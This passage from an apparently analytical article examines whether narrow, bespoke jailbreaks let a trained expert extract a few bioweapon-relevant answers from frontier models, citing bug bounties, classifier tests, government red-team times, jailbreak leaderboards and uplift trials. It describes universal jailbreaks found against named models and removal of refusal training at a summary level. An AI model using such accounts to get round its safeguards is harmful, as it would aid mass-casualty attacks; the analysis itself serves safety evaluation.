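Making only universal jailbreaks harder to find therefore doesn't make the task harder for an expert who needs just a few bespoke ones. But whether a developer can make universal jailbreaks harder to find without doing the same to bespoke ones depends on the kind of defence.

Quick patching mainly adds work for an attacker who relies on a universal jailbreak. The developer in the safety case retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. Suppose that in the invented example a universal jailbreak gives only 30 answers before a patch stops it. The novice would need ten of them, which would take 4,000 hours in total, so he would do better to spend 3,000 hours on bespoke jailbreaks. The patches make no difference to the expert unless they also block the jailbreaks he uses.

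Better classifiers should make both narrow and universal jailbreaks harder to find, because they respond to dangerous content in either kind of attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the paper by Sharma and colleagues, tested a classifier that reads the model's answer together with the request. Red-teamers had needed an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks against the older design, but found only one against the new design, after 100 hours. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks became harder to find (a higher C). Narrow ones probably did too (a higher c), but the test did not measure by how much, because it counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions.

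A developer can also set its classifiers to block more borderline requests. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports Anthropic's view that the wide safety margin on its Claude Fable 5 model makes jailbreaks harder and limits the chance that a narrow one leads to dangerous misuse. The second effect is the one that matters for the expert. Anthropic accepts that the margin also blocks more requests that are harmless, which limits how far a developer can widen it.

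Some answers take more work to get than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computing power needed to break a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. They tested small open models on general safety benchmarks, so the figure may not hold for weapons questions on the best models. But if c, the time per answer, ranged from 4 to 20 hours, five answers could take anywhere from 20 to 100 hours, and an expert can't choose the quick questions if they aren't the ones he needs answered.

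The expert may also have to learn how to jailbreak a model before he gets his first answer. If that takes 100 hours, his total rises from 50 hours to 150. The same 100 hours would add little for a novice who already needs 3,000. This learning time therefore helps the defence most against attackers who need few answers, unless they already have the skill or know someone who does.

The cost also depends on the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for one leading model and found none for two others. An attacker will use whichever model is cheapest to jailbreak among those that can answer his questions, so one developer's improvements raise his costs only if no less protected model can answer them.

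### Where the model's assumptions fail for an expert

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They acknowledge that some are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. Those choices overstate the risk from a novice, but some would understate the risk from an expert.

The assumption that fails most clearly is that an attacker makes the same requests, in the same order, as he would to a model without safeguards. This is reasonable for a novice who needs help with everything. An expert might ask an unguarded model 100 questions for convenience, but ask a guarded one only the five he could not answer any other way. With the example's starting values, the estimate would be 400 hours of jailbreaking for 100 answers, when he really spends 50. He loses the time the other 95 answers would have saved him, but he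 can find them through ordinary research, which he knows how to do.

The model also assumes that the attacker gains little from more than a fixed number of answers a day, which is three in the worked example. In its tests, the developer therefore patches after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes sooner. In real use it patches only every 24 hours. The more frequent patching is meant to make the test realistic for a novice, who would get only about three useful answers from a jailbreak before the next patch. But the test overstates the protection against an expert who wants five answers in one evening, because he could get all five before the next patch in real use, while a red-teamer in the test would face a patch after the third.

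Another assumption is that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. But an expert may fail because he lacks a fact he would never find, however long he looked. The equations can handle this if p_none stays low indefinitely and p_pre jumps once he has the last answer he needs. However, the jump comes at a different point for each expert, so a curve averaged over many experts would rise gradually even though each expert's own curve jumps.

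Treating time as the only barrier can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. In the safety case, the developer counts an account ban as extra hours. That may be fair for a novice who mainly loses time. A specialist with a career and a known identity might worry far more about being reported, which can't be represented well in hours.

Another assumption in the model is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This is probably true of an expert's whole project, but it may not be true of the part that follows his first request to the AI. An expert who has spent a year on the work and is stuck on a single obstacle might finish within days of getting the answer. If the developer measures time from his first use of the AI, his project does not count as an attempt.

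The remaining two assumptions are that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time, and that the attempts are independent of one another. Neither assumption poses a special problem when the attackers are experts. Expected damage does not depend on independence, provided the average chance of success stays the same. But if capable experts make an attempt only once in many years, the developer has almost no data for estimating the yearly number of attempts.

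The safety case also has some safety margins outside the six assumptions, and these may be smaller for an expert. Red-teamers can submit unlimited answers without a penalty for wrong ones. This overstates a novice's chances, because a novice would lose time by acting on a mistake, but it is closer to the position of an expert who can recognise a mistake before acting on it. The grader also scores an answer against everything an unguarded model would have provided. An answer that scores 0.3 may be a failure for a novice but still contain the one detail an expert wanted.

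### Why a month is long enough for one threat and too long for another

The developer in the safety case promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. It may do this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and say the right period depends on the threat.

In the simulation, novices begin attempts at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards fail completely. Attempts already under way keep their progress and speed up from there. The risk still takes three months to cross the threshold, because a novice needs a long time to succeed even with full help from the model.

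This is also why Clymer and colleagues leave the question of fast threats open. The safety case has to show that risk would stay acceptable for the next month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The developer could not show this if a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days, and promising to fix the problem later would not help. The developer would need either a much quicker response or strong evidence beforehand that the safeguards would not fail.

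Restricting access after a month is also too late to stop an expert who collects his answers quickly, even if the rest of his attack is slow. At three answers a day, an expert who needs five has them all by the second day. A novice who needs 300 has only 90 after a month, so losing access then leaves him without the other 210.

A recent cybersecurity case shows how quickly a developer can act when it has to. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received an export-control order at 5:21pm on June 12 and had to disable Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all customers. The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the concern was a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought the reported method had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that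 other public models could also find.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The suspension and the fix both came well within a month, in response to a jailbreak that was not universal. But the government ordered the suspension, so the case is weak evidence of when a developer would choose to restrict access itself.

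It also began with a report from the Amazon researchers who had found the method. An expert attacker would have good reason to keep a bespoke jailbreak to himself. The imaginary developer in the safety case looks for new jailbreaks on the internet, pays people to report them, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. These methods would not find a jailbreak that one person made for his own questions and never shared, so the month would begin only if the developer noticed his attempts in its own records.

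## Who the attacker would have to be, and what a model adds for such a person

The cost estimates so far assumed an expert who needs about five answers and can do everything else himself. Whether such a person exists depends mainly on two of the argument's premises: that he can do most of the work, and that the model is his best source for the rest. The first premise makes the second less likely, because experts usually have other sources.

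### What he must already have

The attacker needs relevant training, practical skill in the particular techniques, a place to work, materials, money, months of free time and any helpers the project requires. He also has to want to kill a great many people, and to keep wanting to for the length of the project. Knowledge must be the only thing he lacks.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, sorts possible biological attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The expert with a few knowledge gaps belongs in the second class, which covers groups of one to five people with doctorates in a relevant field, a budget of $10,000 to $1 million, and possibly access to a university laboratory.

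A relevant doctorate may not be enough, though. The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed sharply about how hard it is to reproduce a known pathogen. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate and laboratory experience would struggle outside their own specialism, which would mean that far fewer people can do "most of the work" than the word "expert" suggests. Others thought most novices could manage with online courses, in which case experts would hardly need a model.

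Much of this disagreement is about tacit knowledge, or skill gained through practice. Those who stress it cite techniques that take weeks to learn and fixes for failed experiments that laboratory teams never write down. Sceptics reply that many of the standard examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that procedures have since become simpler and video tutorials have become common.

These examples mix manual skill, which comes only with practice, and unwritten facts, such as the fix for a failed experiment, which somebody could write down. Models seem to know many such facts. Righetti notes that in 2024 OpenAI's models could already answer many questions that specialists had written to be obscure to outsiders, including some that would normally mean tracking down a paper's authors. So the attacker in the argument has the manual skill but lacks unwritten facts. Someone with all the facts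 and no practice gets little from any jailbreak.

### Why a better expert may gain less

Righetti focuses on non-experts partly because a model adds little for anyone who would probably succeed without it. He cites a 2024 assessment in which Rose and colleagues estimated the chance of success at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. Someone who starts at 75% can gain at most 25 percentage points from a model.

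However, a few answers won't necessarily help someone much, even if they have a lot of room to improve. A novice who starts at 2% could gain up to 98 points, but three answers would provide almost none of that gain.

A simple calculation, made for this reference, separates the two effects. Let s be the attacker's chance of success once he knows everything he needs, k the number of gaps in his knowledge, and q his chance of filling any one gap without the model. His chance of success is s × q^k without the model, and s if bespoke jailbreaks fill every gap. All the values in the table are invented.

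| Attacker | s | k | q | Without the model | With the answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading specialist with one gap | 80% | 1 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
| Expert with good other sources | 60% | 3 | 90% | 44% | 60% | 16 points |
| Expert with poor other sources | 60% | 3 | 50% | 7.5% | 60% | 52.5 points |
| Novice who gets 3 answers out of 30 | 5% | 30 | 50% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 |

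The two experts in the middle have the same skill and the same number of gaps. The model adds more than three times as much for one of them only because he has a harder time finding the answers elsewhere. The quality of an expert's other sources can matter just as much as how few answers he needs, though arguments about bespoke jailbreaks tend to focus on the number of answers.

The argument therefore works best for someone who is good at the practical work but cut off from the usual help. He might have left his field, or he might lack knowledge from a neighbouring field where he knows nobody. He might also have knowledgeable colleagues but be afraid to ask them.

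### How many such people there are, and what stops them

Righetti estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He multiplies together the number of possible attackers, their chances of succeeding in the laboratory and in mounting an attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and the likely deaths.

His estimate for people with doctorates in laboratory biology starts from about 2,600 relevant American degrees a year. He multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduates, a factor that allows for smaller classes in the past and faded skills. He then multiplies by 0.6 to count only those who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is somewhat under 100,000 people. After comparing it with private estimates, he settles on 150,000, with a range from 40,000 to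 400,000.

He guesses that about 20% of them could do the laboratory work and that 65% of those would get past the other obstacles, including detection. About 22,000 people remain. (His summary tables describe the second percentage as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

Very few of these people would want to try. Righetti estimates the rate at 0.3 per million per year, which implies about a 0.35% chance each year that a capable expert makes an attempt, or roughly one attempt every 300 years. His range runs from one attempt every 5,000 years to one every 17 years.

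Motive is the least certain part of the estimate. One database lists only 13 individuals who sought biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and Righetti judges that about two people with science degrees in those 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. The forecasters and biosecurity specialists he surveyed gave much higher rates for experts, between 1 and 100 per million. He treats these rates as an upper limit, because some respondents seem to have misread the question. But he warns that public records miss plots that the police kept quiet or the plotters abandoned.

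Several things seem to hold people back from attacking with a contagious disease. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want to kill as many people as possible, and simpler weapons serve that purpose. A contagious disease would also kill people on the attacker's own side. Lone attackers usually choose simple plots, and no terrorist has yet succeeded with a contagious agent. But none of these restraints is complete. Someone who acts alone may have no side to protect, a few ideologies welcome indiscriminate death, and the novelty of such an attack could appeal to someone who wants to shock.

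Many of the remaining attackers would give up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. An answer from a model that saved months of trial and error could keep an expert going who would otherwise have quit partway.

Expertise and intent sometimes coincide. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five people, was Bruce Ivins, a researcher who worked on the agent used in them. If the FBI was right, he had the training, the access and the motive, and he needed no outside adviser. The most capable attackers may likewise not need a model's help.

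Multiplying Righetti's central estimates for each group implies that experts account for roughly three-quarters of the attacks he would expect today, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in his model. In his main AI scenario, an AI model raises the success rate of science graduates in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. He assumes that it also doubles the experts' rate, from 20% to 40%. The total risk rises about sevenfold, and experts contribute only about 12% of the increase.

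The same figures give a rough idea of how much bespoke jailbreaks could matter. About 120,000 of the 150,000 experts would fail in the laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of those would fail only because they lack a few answers that the model alone can give. With Righetti's other estimates unchanged, supplying those answers would add about one attempt every 430 years. Since he thinks one release in five would become an epidemic, with 2.5 million deaths on average, that means about 1,200 expected deaths a year. His main AI scenario adds 12,000 a year. If the share were 50%, the figure would be nearly 6,000.

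The estimated risk is smaller than the risk from novices but not negligible. The estimate is also extremely rough, because uncertainty about motive alone could make it ten times larger or smaller.

### What Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, is the best-known historical test of whether trained people and money are enough. It had earlier tried to make biological weapons. Its members included trained scientists, and Righetti cites estimates that it was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion in today's money and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction.

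The biological programme failed repeatedly, and the cult turned to chemical weapons instead. The most detailed public account, which Righetti draws on, is a study by Danzig and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security. It describes failures in both producing and releasing the agents. Righetti reports that poor laboratory conditions plausibly caused one of the production failures. Danzig and colleagues also found that the cult's rigid hierarchy made the programmes easy to start and fund but distorted how members developed and judged them.

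This history counts against a casual reading of the first premise. An attacker can have scientific training, a large budget, willing helpers and years of effort, and still be far from able to do most of the work. Aum also went wrong at more than one stage, so its programme does not seem to have been missing only one or two facts. Part of its trouble was organisational, and a correct answer is of limited use to a group whose members cannot safely tell their leader that the last batch was worthless.

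An experienced specialist might have quickly spotted the causes of some of the cult's failures, though the history cannot show what the group would have done with one on call. But reviewing each failure and suggesting what to try next would take months of consultation. A group that wanted this from a model would need a universal jailbreak rather than a few bespoke ones.

Aum is also only one group, from three decades ago. Unlike Aum, a lone expert has no hierarchy to mislead him, but he also has no colleagues to notice his mistakes. Aum was also unusually persistent, carrying on through a series of failures that, by Righetti's estimates, would have made most people give up.

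### What models have done for novices

The largest laboratory trial so far tested people with almost no experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help when almost nothing blocked their answers. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

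The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

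The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even the few who succeeded had not shown that they could complete the whole project.

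Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some of these skills better by watching. But the researchers had expected one task to be hard because it seemed to need tacit knowledge, and 55% of the participants without models completed it. People who count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may have misjudged which parts of the work depend on it.

Novices gain far more from models on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them.

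Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds. On three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, novices with models beat experts without them, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The experts' scores are as informative for this argument as the novices'. Experts scored between 22% and 33% on the three sets for which Zhang and colleagues report their results in detail. Specialists evidently have many gaps in their knowledge, at least on questions written to be hard. Models working alone did better than the experts on most of these sets. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical questions chosen from their own areas. This is the best evidence for the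 third premise, because it suggests that a model often has knowledge that an individual specialist lacks.

Zhang and colleagues used language models to analyse what participants had written, and in 89.6% of cases found no indication of difficulty getting sensitive information. Their summary makes the stronger claim that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty despite safeguards, but a participant who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count towards that figure. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the one model available to them that Anthropic had released under its ASL-3 protections. The finding supports the view that ordinary refusals did little to stop novices in 2025, but it is very little evidence of what a specialist would face today.

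### What models have done for experts

Hong and colleagues suggest a reason why results for novices may not carry over to experts. A trained person can ask a precise question, notice errors in the answer, and fit it into work he already understands. The novices in their trial often could not do these things, and those who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. The novices in the computer study also failed to get the best from the models, often scoring worse than the models did alone.

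If that explanation is right, experts might gain more from a model than novices do, even though they have less to learn. OpenAI's 2024 study of an early version of GPT-4 tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on planning tasks, using a research version of the model with weaker guardrails. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that experts benefit more.

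Later models have had clearer effects. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) reported that people with doctorates scored about twice as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a study of 33 biologists with doctorates, who averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, a statistically significant difference. The assessors considered none of the plans fully viable. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

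These findings make it hard to argue that experts already know everything a model could tell them. It is less clear how far they support the claim that a few bespoke jailbreaks would be enough for an expert attacker, because they all come from written work. No published trial seems to have measured what a model adds for experts in a laboratory. An expert's plan may score higher because the expert learned one decisive fact, or only because the expert wrote a more complete document in the time allowed.

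The experts could also consult the model as often as they liked, whereas the attacker in this argument gets three or five answers and then has to carry on alone. A bespoke jailbreak would provide nearly all of the gain if most of it comes from one or two facts, but only a fraction if most of it comes from a long exchange in which the model reviews a draft, finds weaknesses and suggests changes. Nobody appears to have run a trial that limits the number of answers, so the existing results are compatible with either possibility.

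Experts, too, can do worse when they consult a model. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, people with graduate training in biology worked on a question outside their own field. Those with access to models did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models' false statements misled them. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the participants resemble the attacker who lacks knowledge of a neighbouring specialism.

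### An expert with a known weapon, between CB-1 and CB-2

An expert who pursues a known weapon falls between Anthropic's two capability levels, since CB-1 concerns people with basic training and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. This gap could matter if, for example, a model doubled experts' success rate from 20% to 40%, as in Righetti's scenario, but did not help people with only a first degree. Such a model would not reach CB-1, and it need not reach CB-2 either, because the weapon is known and the model replaces no world-leading specialist. Yet on Righetti's central estimates it would increase the expected number of attacks by about three-quarters, since experts make up that share of the attackers to begin with. A developer that tested the model only on novices would not detect the experts' gain.

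Such a model is most likely to appear at an early stage, when it knows enough to answer a specialist's precise question but cannot yet guide a beginner through a whole project. Anthropic's models are past that stage. The company already treats them as having crossed CB-1, so they need safeguards in any case, and the gap between the help they give specialists and beginners now determines only how strong those safeguards must be.

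The gap may matter more for developers whose models are less capable. A company that finds no uplift for novices may release a model with light safeguards, or let anyone download the model itself, without checking whether it helps specialists.

### Whether he could get the answers elsewhere

A specialist's first alternative to a model is the published literature. One of the eight problem sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues tests how much a model adds for someone who already has the right paper, because participants in both groups received the article it was based on. Those without models scored 0.58 and those with models 0.53, making it the only set on which models gave no measurable advantage. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the comparison imperfect, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed most of the benefit.

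An expert is much more likely than a novice to find the right paper without help, because he knows the terms to search for and the groups that publish on the subject. He can also follow an article written for other specialists. The literature is less useful to him when the detail he needs is scattered over many articles or missing from all of them. Righetti notes that published procedures can be incomplete in this way, and that even a complete one often needs adjustment before it works in a different laboratory. A model trained on the literature of a whole field can help him most with these gaps and adjustments.

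Colleagues are often the best source of unwritten knowledge, but a person planning an attack has reason to avoid them. Attackers who act alone are poor at keeping secrets. Of the studies that Righetti collects, one found that 26% revealed specific intentions beforehand, and another found that 76% gave something away. Each question to a colleague adds to the risk of exposure. A model may seem more private, although the developer can read the conversation, so an expert could prefer a jailbreak even when a colleague knows the answer. The model then adds secrecy rather than knowledge, which still counts as uplift if the expert would otherwise have given up.

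Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, are the alternative that is improving fastest. Their developers cannot patch them or monitor how people use them. Gopal and colleagues showed in 2023 that people can cheaply remove a model's refusal training by training it a little further. If such a model can answer an attacker's question, the attacker does not need a jailbreak.

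Open-weight models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones, so bespoke jailbreaks matter for questions that a leading closed model can answer but that the attacker can't answer with any open-weight model or the literature he can find. Some such questions surely exist, given how models compare with specialists on the hardest tests. Which questions these are keeps changing, because open-weight models catch up on older questions while new closed models become able to answer harder ones. To find out whether its safeguards against single answers protect anyone, a developer would have to compare experts using its own model with experts using the best open-weight model, and not only with experts using a search engine.

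## How hard it is to get a single answer past current safeguards

The argument about experts also depends on the attacker being able to get each answer he needs with a manageable amount of effort. Red teams have spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards around weapons questions, but they were nearly always testing how many questions one person or method could get answered. Their results put some limits on how much effort it takes to get a single chosen answer, but they don't measure it directly.

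### The first bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran the best-documented of these exercises on a prototype of their classifiers. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The group included academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers, all of whom received a description of how the system was built. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate on self-reported hours, so it may be too high, and their summary gives a more cautious figure of "over 3,000".

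To grade the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer the ten target questions. They used its answers to list the key information for each question, and a language model scored each participant's answers against the list. An answer earned money if it got at least half the average score of the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

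Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions at half detail, though nine answered more than six. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports combined.

The prototype therefore succeeded against universal jailbreaks but partly failed against bespoke ones, since people did get particular questions answered.

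The scores probably overstate the failure. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Long answers could earn points through length alone, and many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. But participants also had little reason to improve an answer once it reached half detail and earned its payment. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far more than any company could accept in a product.

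The hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so an average success rate is a poor guide to how hard it would be to get one chosen answer. Sharma and colleagues recommend that testers pick questions a real attacker would need answered, but they deliberately chose their own ten so that the answers would not be dangerous to reveal. Real gaps in a specialist's knowledge could be easier or harder to fill.

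Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary of the research, reports one universal jailbreak in the first bounty, but the original paper reports none. The later figure may include a jailbreak from subsequent tests, or one that looked universal at first but turned out to depend on an engineering fault. The fault let participants keep receiving an answer for up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged it. That much text would be of little use to a novice, but it could easily contain the one fact an expert lacked.

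### What six answers out of ten would be worth

The best participant's result gives a rough idea of how much such success would help an expert. Suppose an attacker can get full answers to six of the ten questions, and the ones he needs are a random draw from the ten. The table shows his chance of getting every answer he needs, both in this case and if he can get answers to seven questions, the lowest number that any of the nine best reports achieved at half detail.

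| Answers he needs | Six of ten open | Seven of ten open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 33% | 47% |
| 3 | 17% | 29% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 8.3% |

So an expert with one gap would probably have got what he wanted from the prototype, and an expert with five gaps almost certainly would not. Even going from one gap to two lowers his chance of success from better than even to one in three. When people say that an expert needs "a few" answers, the safeguards could be weak or strong against him, depending on how many answers they mean.

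The calculation is limited because it uses the results of the best of more than a hundred attackers, against an early system. It also treats all the questions as equally hard, when they differed greatly. An expert's gaps are likely to come from one specialism. If the questions in that specialism tend to be either all easy or all hard to get answered, the expert's chance of getting all five answers could be much closer to 60% than to 2.4%.

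The bounty also paid by the number of questions answered, which gave participants a reason to move on from a hard one. Someone who spent the whole time on a single question might have done better on it.

Sharma and colleagues put the same best result into their own illustrative model, in which an attacker must complete every step of a process. He gets a full answer for 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one for the rest. He completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one, for an average of 77%, compared with 95% using an unguarded AI model. Over 50 steps, they estimate, the safeguards cut his chance of completing the whole process by about five orders of magnitude.

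Under the same assumptions, safeguards give much less protection when the attacker needs the model for only a few steps. His chance of completing three steps falls from 86% to 46%, and of completing one from 95% to 77%. These figures show weaker protection than the table does because they count half-detailed answers in the attacker's favour. That seems fair for an expert who can work out the rest, but too generous if the missing half contains what he needed.

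### The January 2026 classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested several newer designs in the same way, with eight target questions. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final version, which Anthropic built for everyday use. None found a method that answered all eight questions at half detail. After 30 hours, one found a method that answered more than five. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, so a company could run it in practice.

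This is a strong result against universal jailbreaks, but for an expert, the one finding matters more than the absence of a universal jailbreak. A method that answers six of the eight questions has a 75% chance of answering one chosen at random, and a 36% chance of answering all three if three are chosen. A method that answered only five would not have counted as a high-risk finding, although it would still answer a random question 63% of the time. The headline count therefore leaves out most of the jailbreaks that would interest an expert. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that red-teamers still found non-universal jailbreaks in these tests.

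One finding is also too few to show how much the final version improved on the older ones. The oldest design in the comparison had 13 such findings in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Attempts by different people at different times aren't strictly comparable either.

Experts working outside the bounty programme did better than its participants. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that these experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty tests only what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, so a more skilled or patient attacker may find jailbreaks they missed.

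### What government testers have broken

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the most skilled testers. Davies, who leads its red team, reported in his December 2025 talk that the team had broken every model it had tried. The team needed about ten minutes to break one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. According to UKTN (2025), the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the same roughly 40-fold increase in time.

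The times also varied with the subject and the developer. On one model, biological requests took about five hours and other harmful requests about ten minutes. Across developers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies calls time a rough metric. He attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of requests, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. An expert's question gets the stronger protection only if the developer included it in that set.

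All these times are for universal jailbreaks, but they are also upper limits on how long the same team would need to get a single answer within the jailbreak's range. If a team can find a jailbreak that works on most biological questions in five hours, needing three hundred answers instead of three makes little difference to it.

The cap applies only to people with similar skill. AISI's red team does this work full time, builds its own tools, and presumably doesn't have to worry about losing its accounts or being reported. No one has published a figure for how long a biologist who had never attacked a model would need.

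AISI's results from 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity. In April its red team found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including ones that had the model carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

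CNAS recounts that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours and took days to extend it to long tasks. The extra time is useful protection against someone who needs the model to work through a whole project, but not against someone whose question fits into one exchange. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model nevertheless concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Both descriptions can be right if very few people can do what AISI does.

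Jailbreaks may not stay hard to find. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and CNAS thinks the method has made jailbreaks easier to find again. Automation would weaken the objection that few biologists are also good at jailbreaking, because a biologist would need only the tool.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, with the same biological safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but this finding is about cybersecurity. It does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and it would not cover a method that got the model to answer a single biological question.

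### How much the developer matters

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models across five threat areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. They tried 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from known components and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

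| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

For the two weaker models, getting a single answer is close to trivial in the areas where the jailbreaks worked. But results vary by area. The expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, down from ten on Grok 4.3, yet the newer model was as easy or easier to break in the other four areas. A developer's total across all areas can therefore mislead anyone worried about one kind of weapon.

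The zeros for the two stronger models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are harder to interpret. A jailbreak that succeeded on 70% of biological requests would miss the threshold, but it would still give an expert about a one-in-three chance of getting all three answers they chose, if success on each request were independent. Timm and colleagues write that expert guidance raised the average success rate for every model, which would mean that even these two answered some requests. This is uncertain because a caption in the same report limits the claim to the susceptible models.

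The comparison also excludes attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which AISI has used against the strongest defences. The zeros show that the two models resist widely available methods, and that resistance would stop many experts with no special skill in jailbreaking. Other methods may still work. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

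OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who completes one step will still meet safeguards at the others. This argument works well against an attacker who needs the model's help at every step. But an expert who needs help with only one or two steps never sends the requests that the other safeguards could block.

### The measurement that is missing

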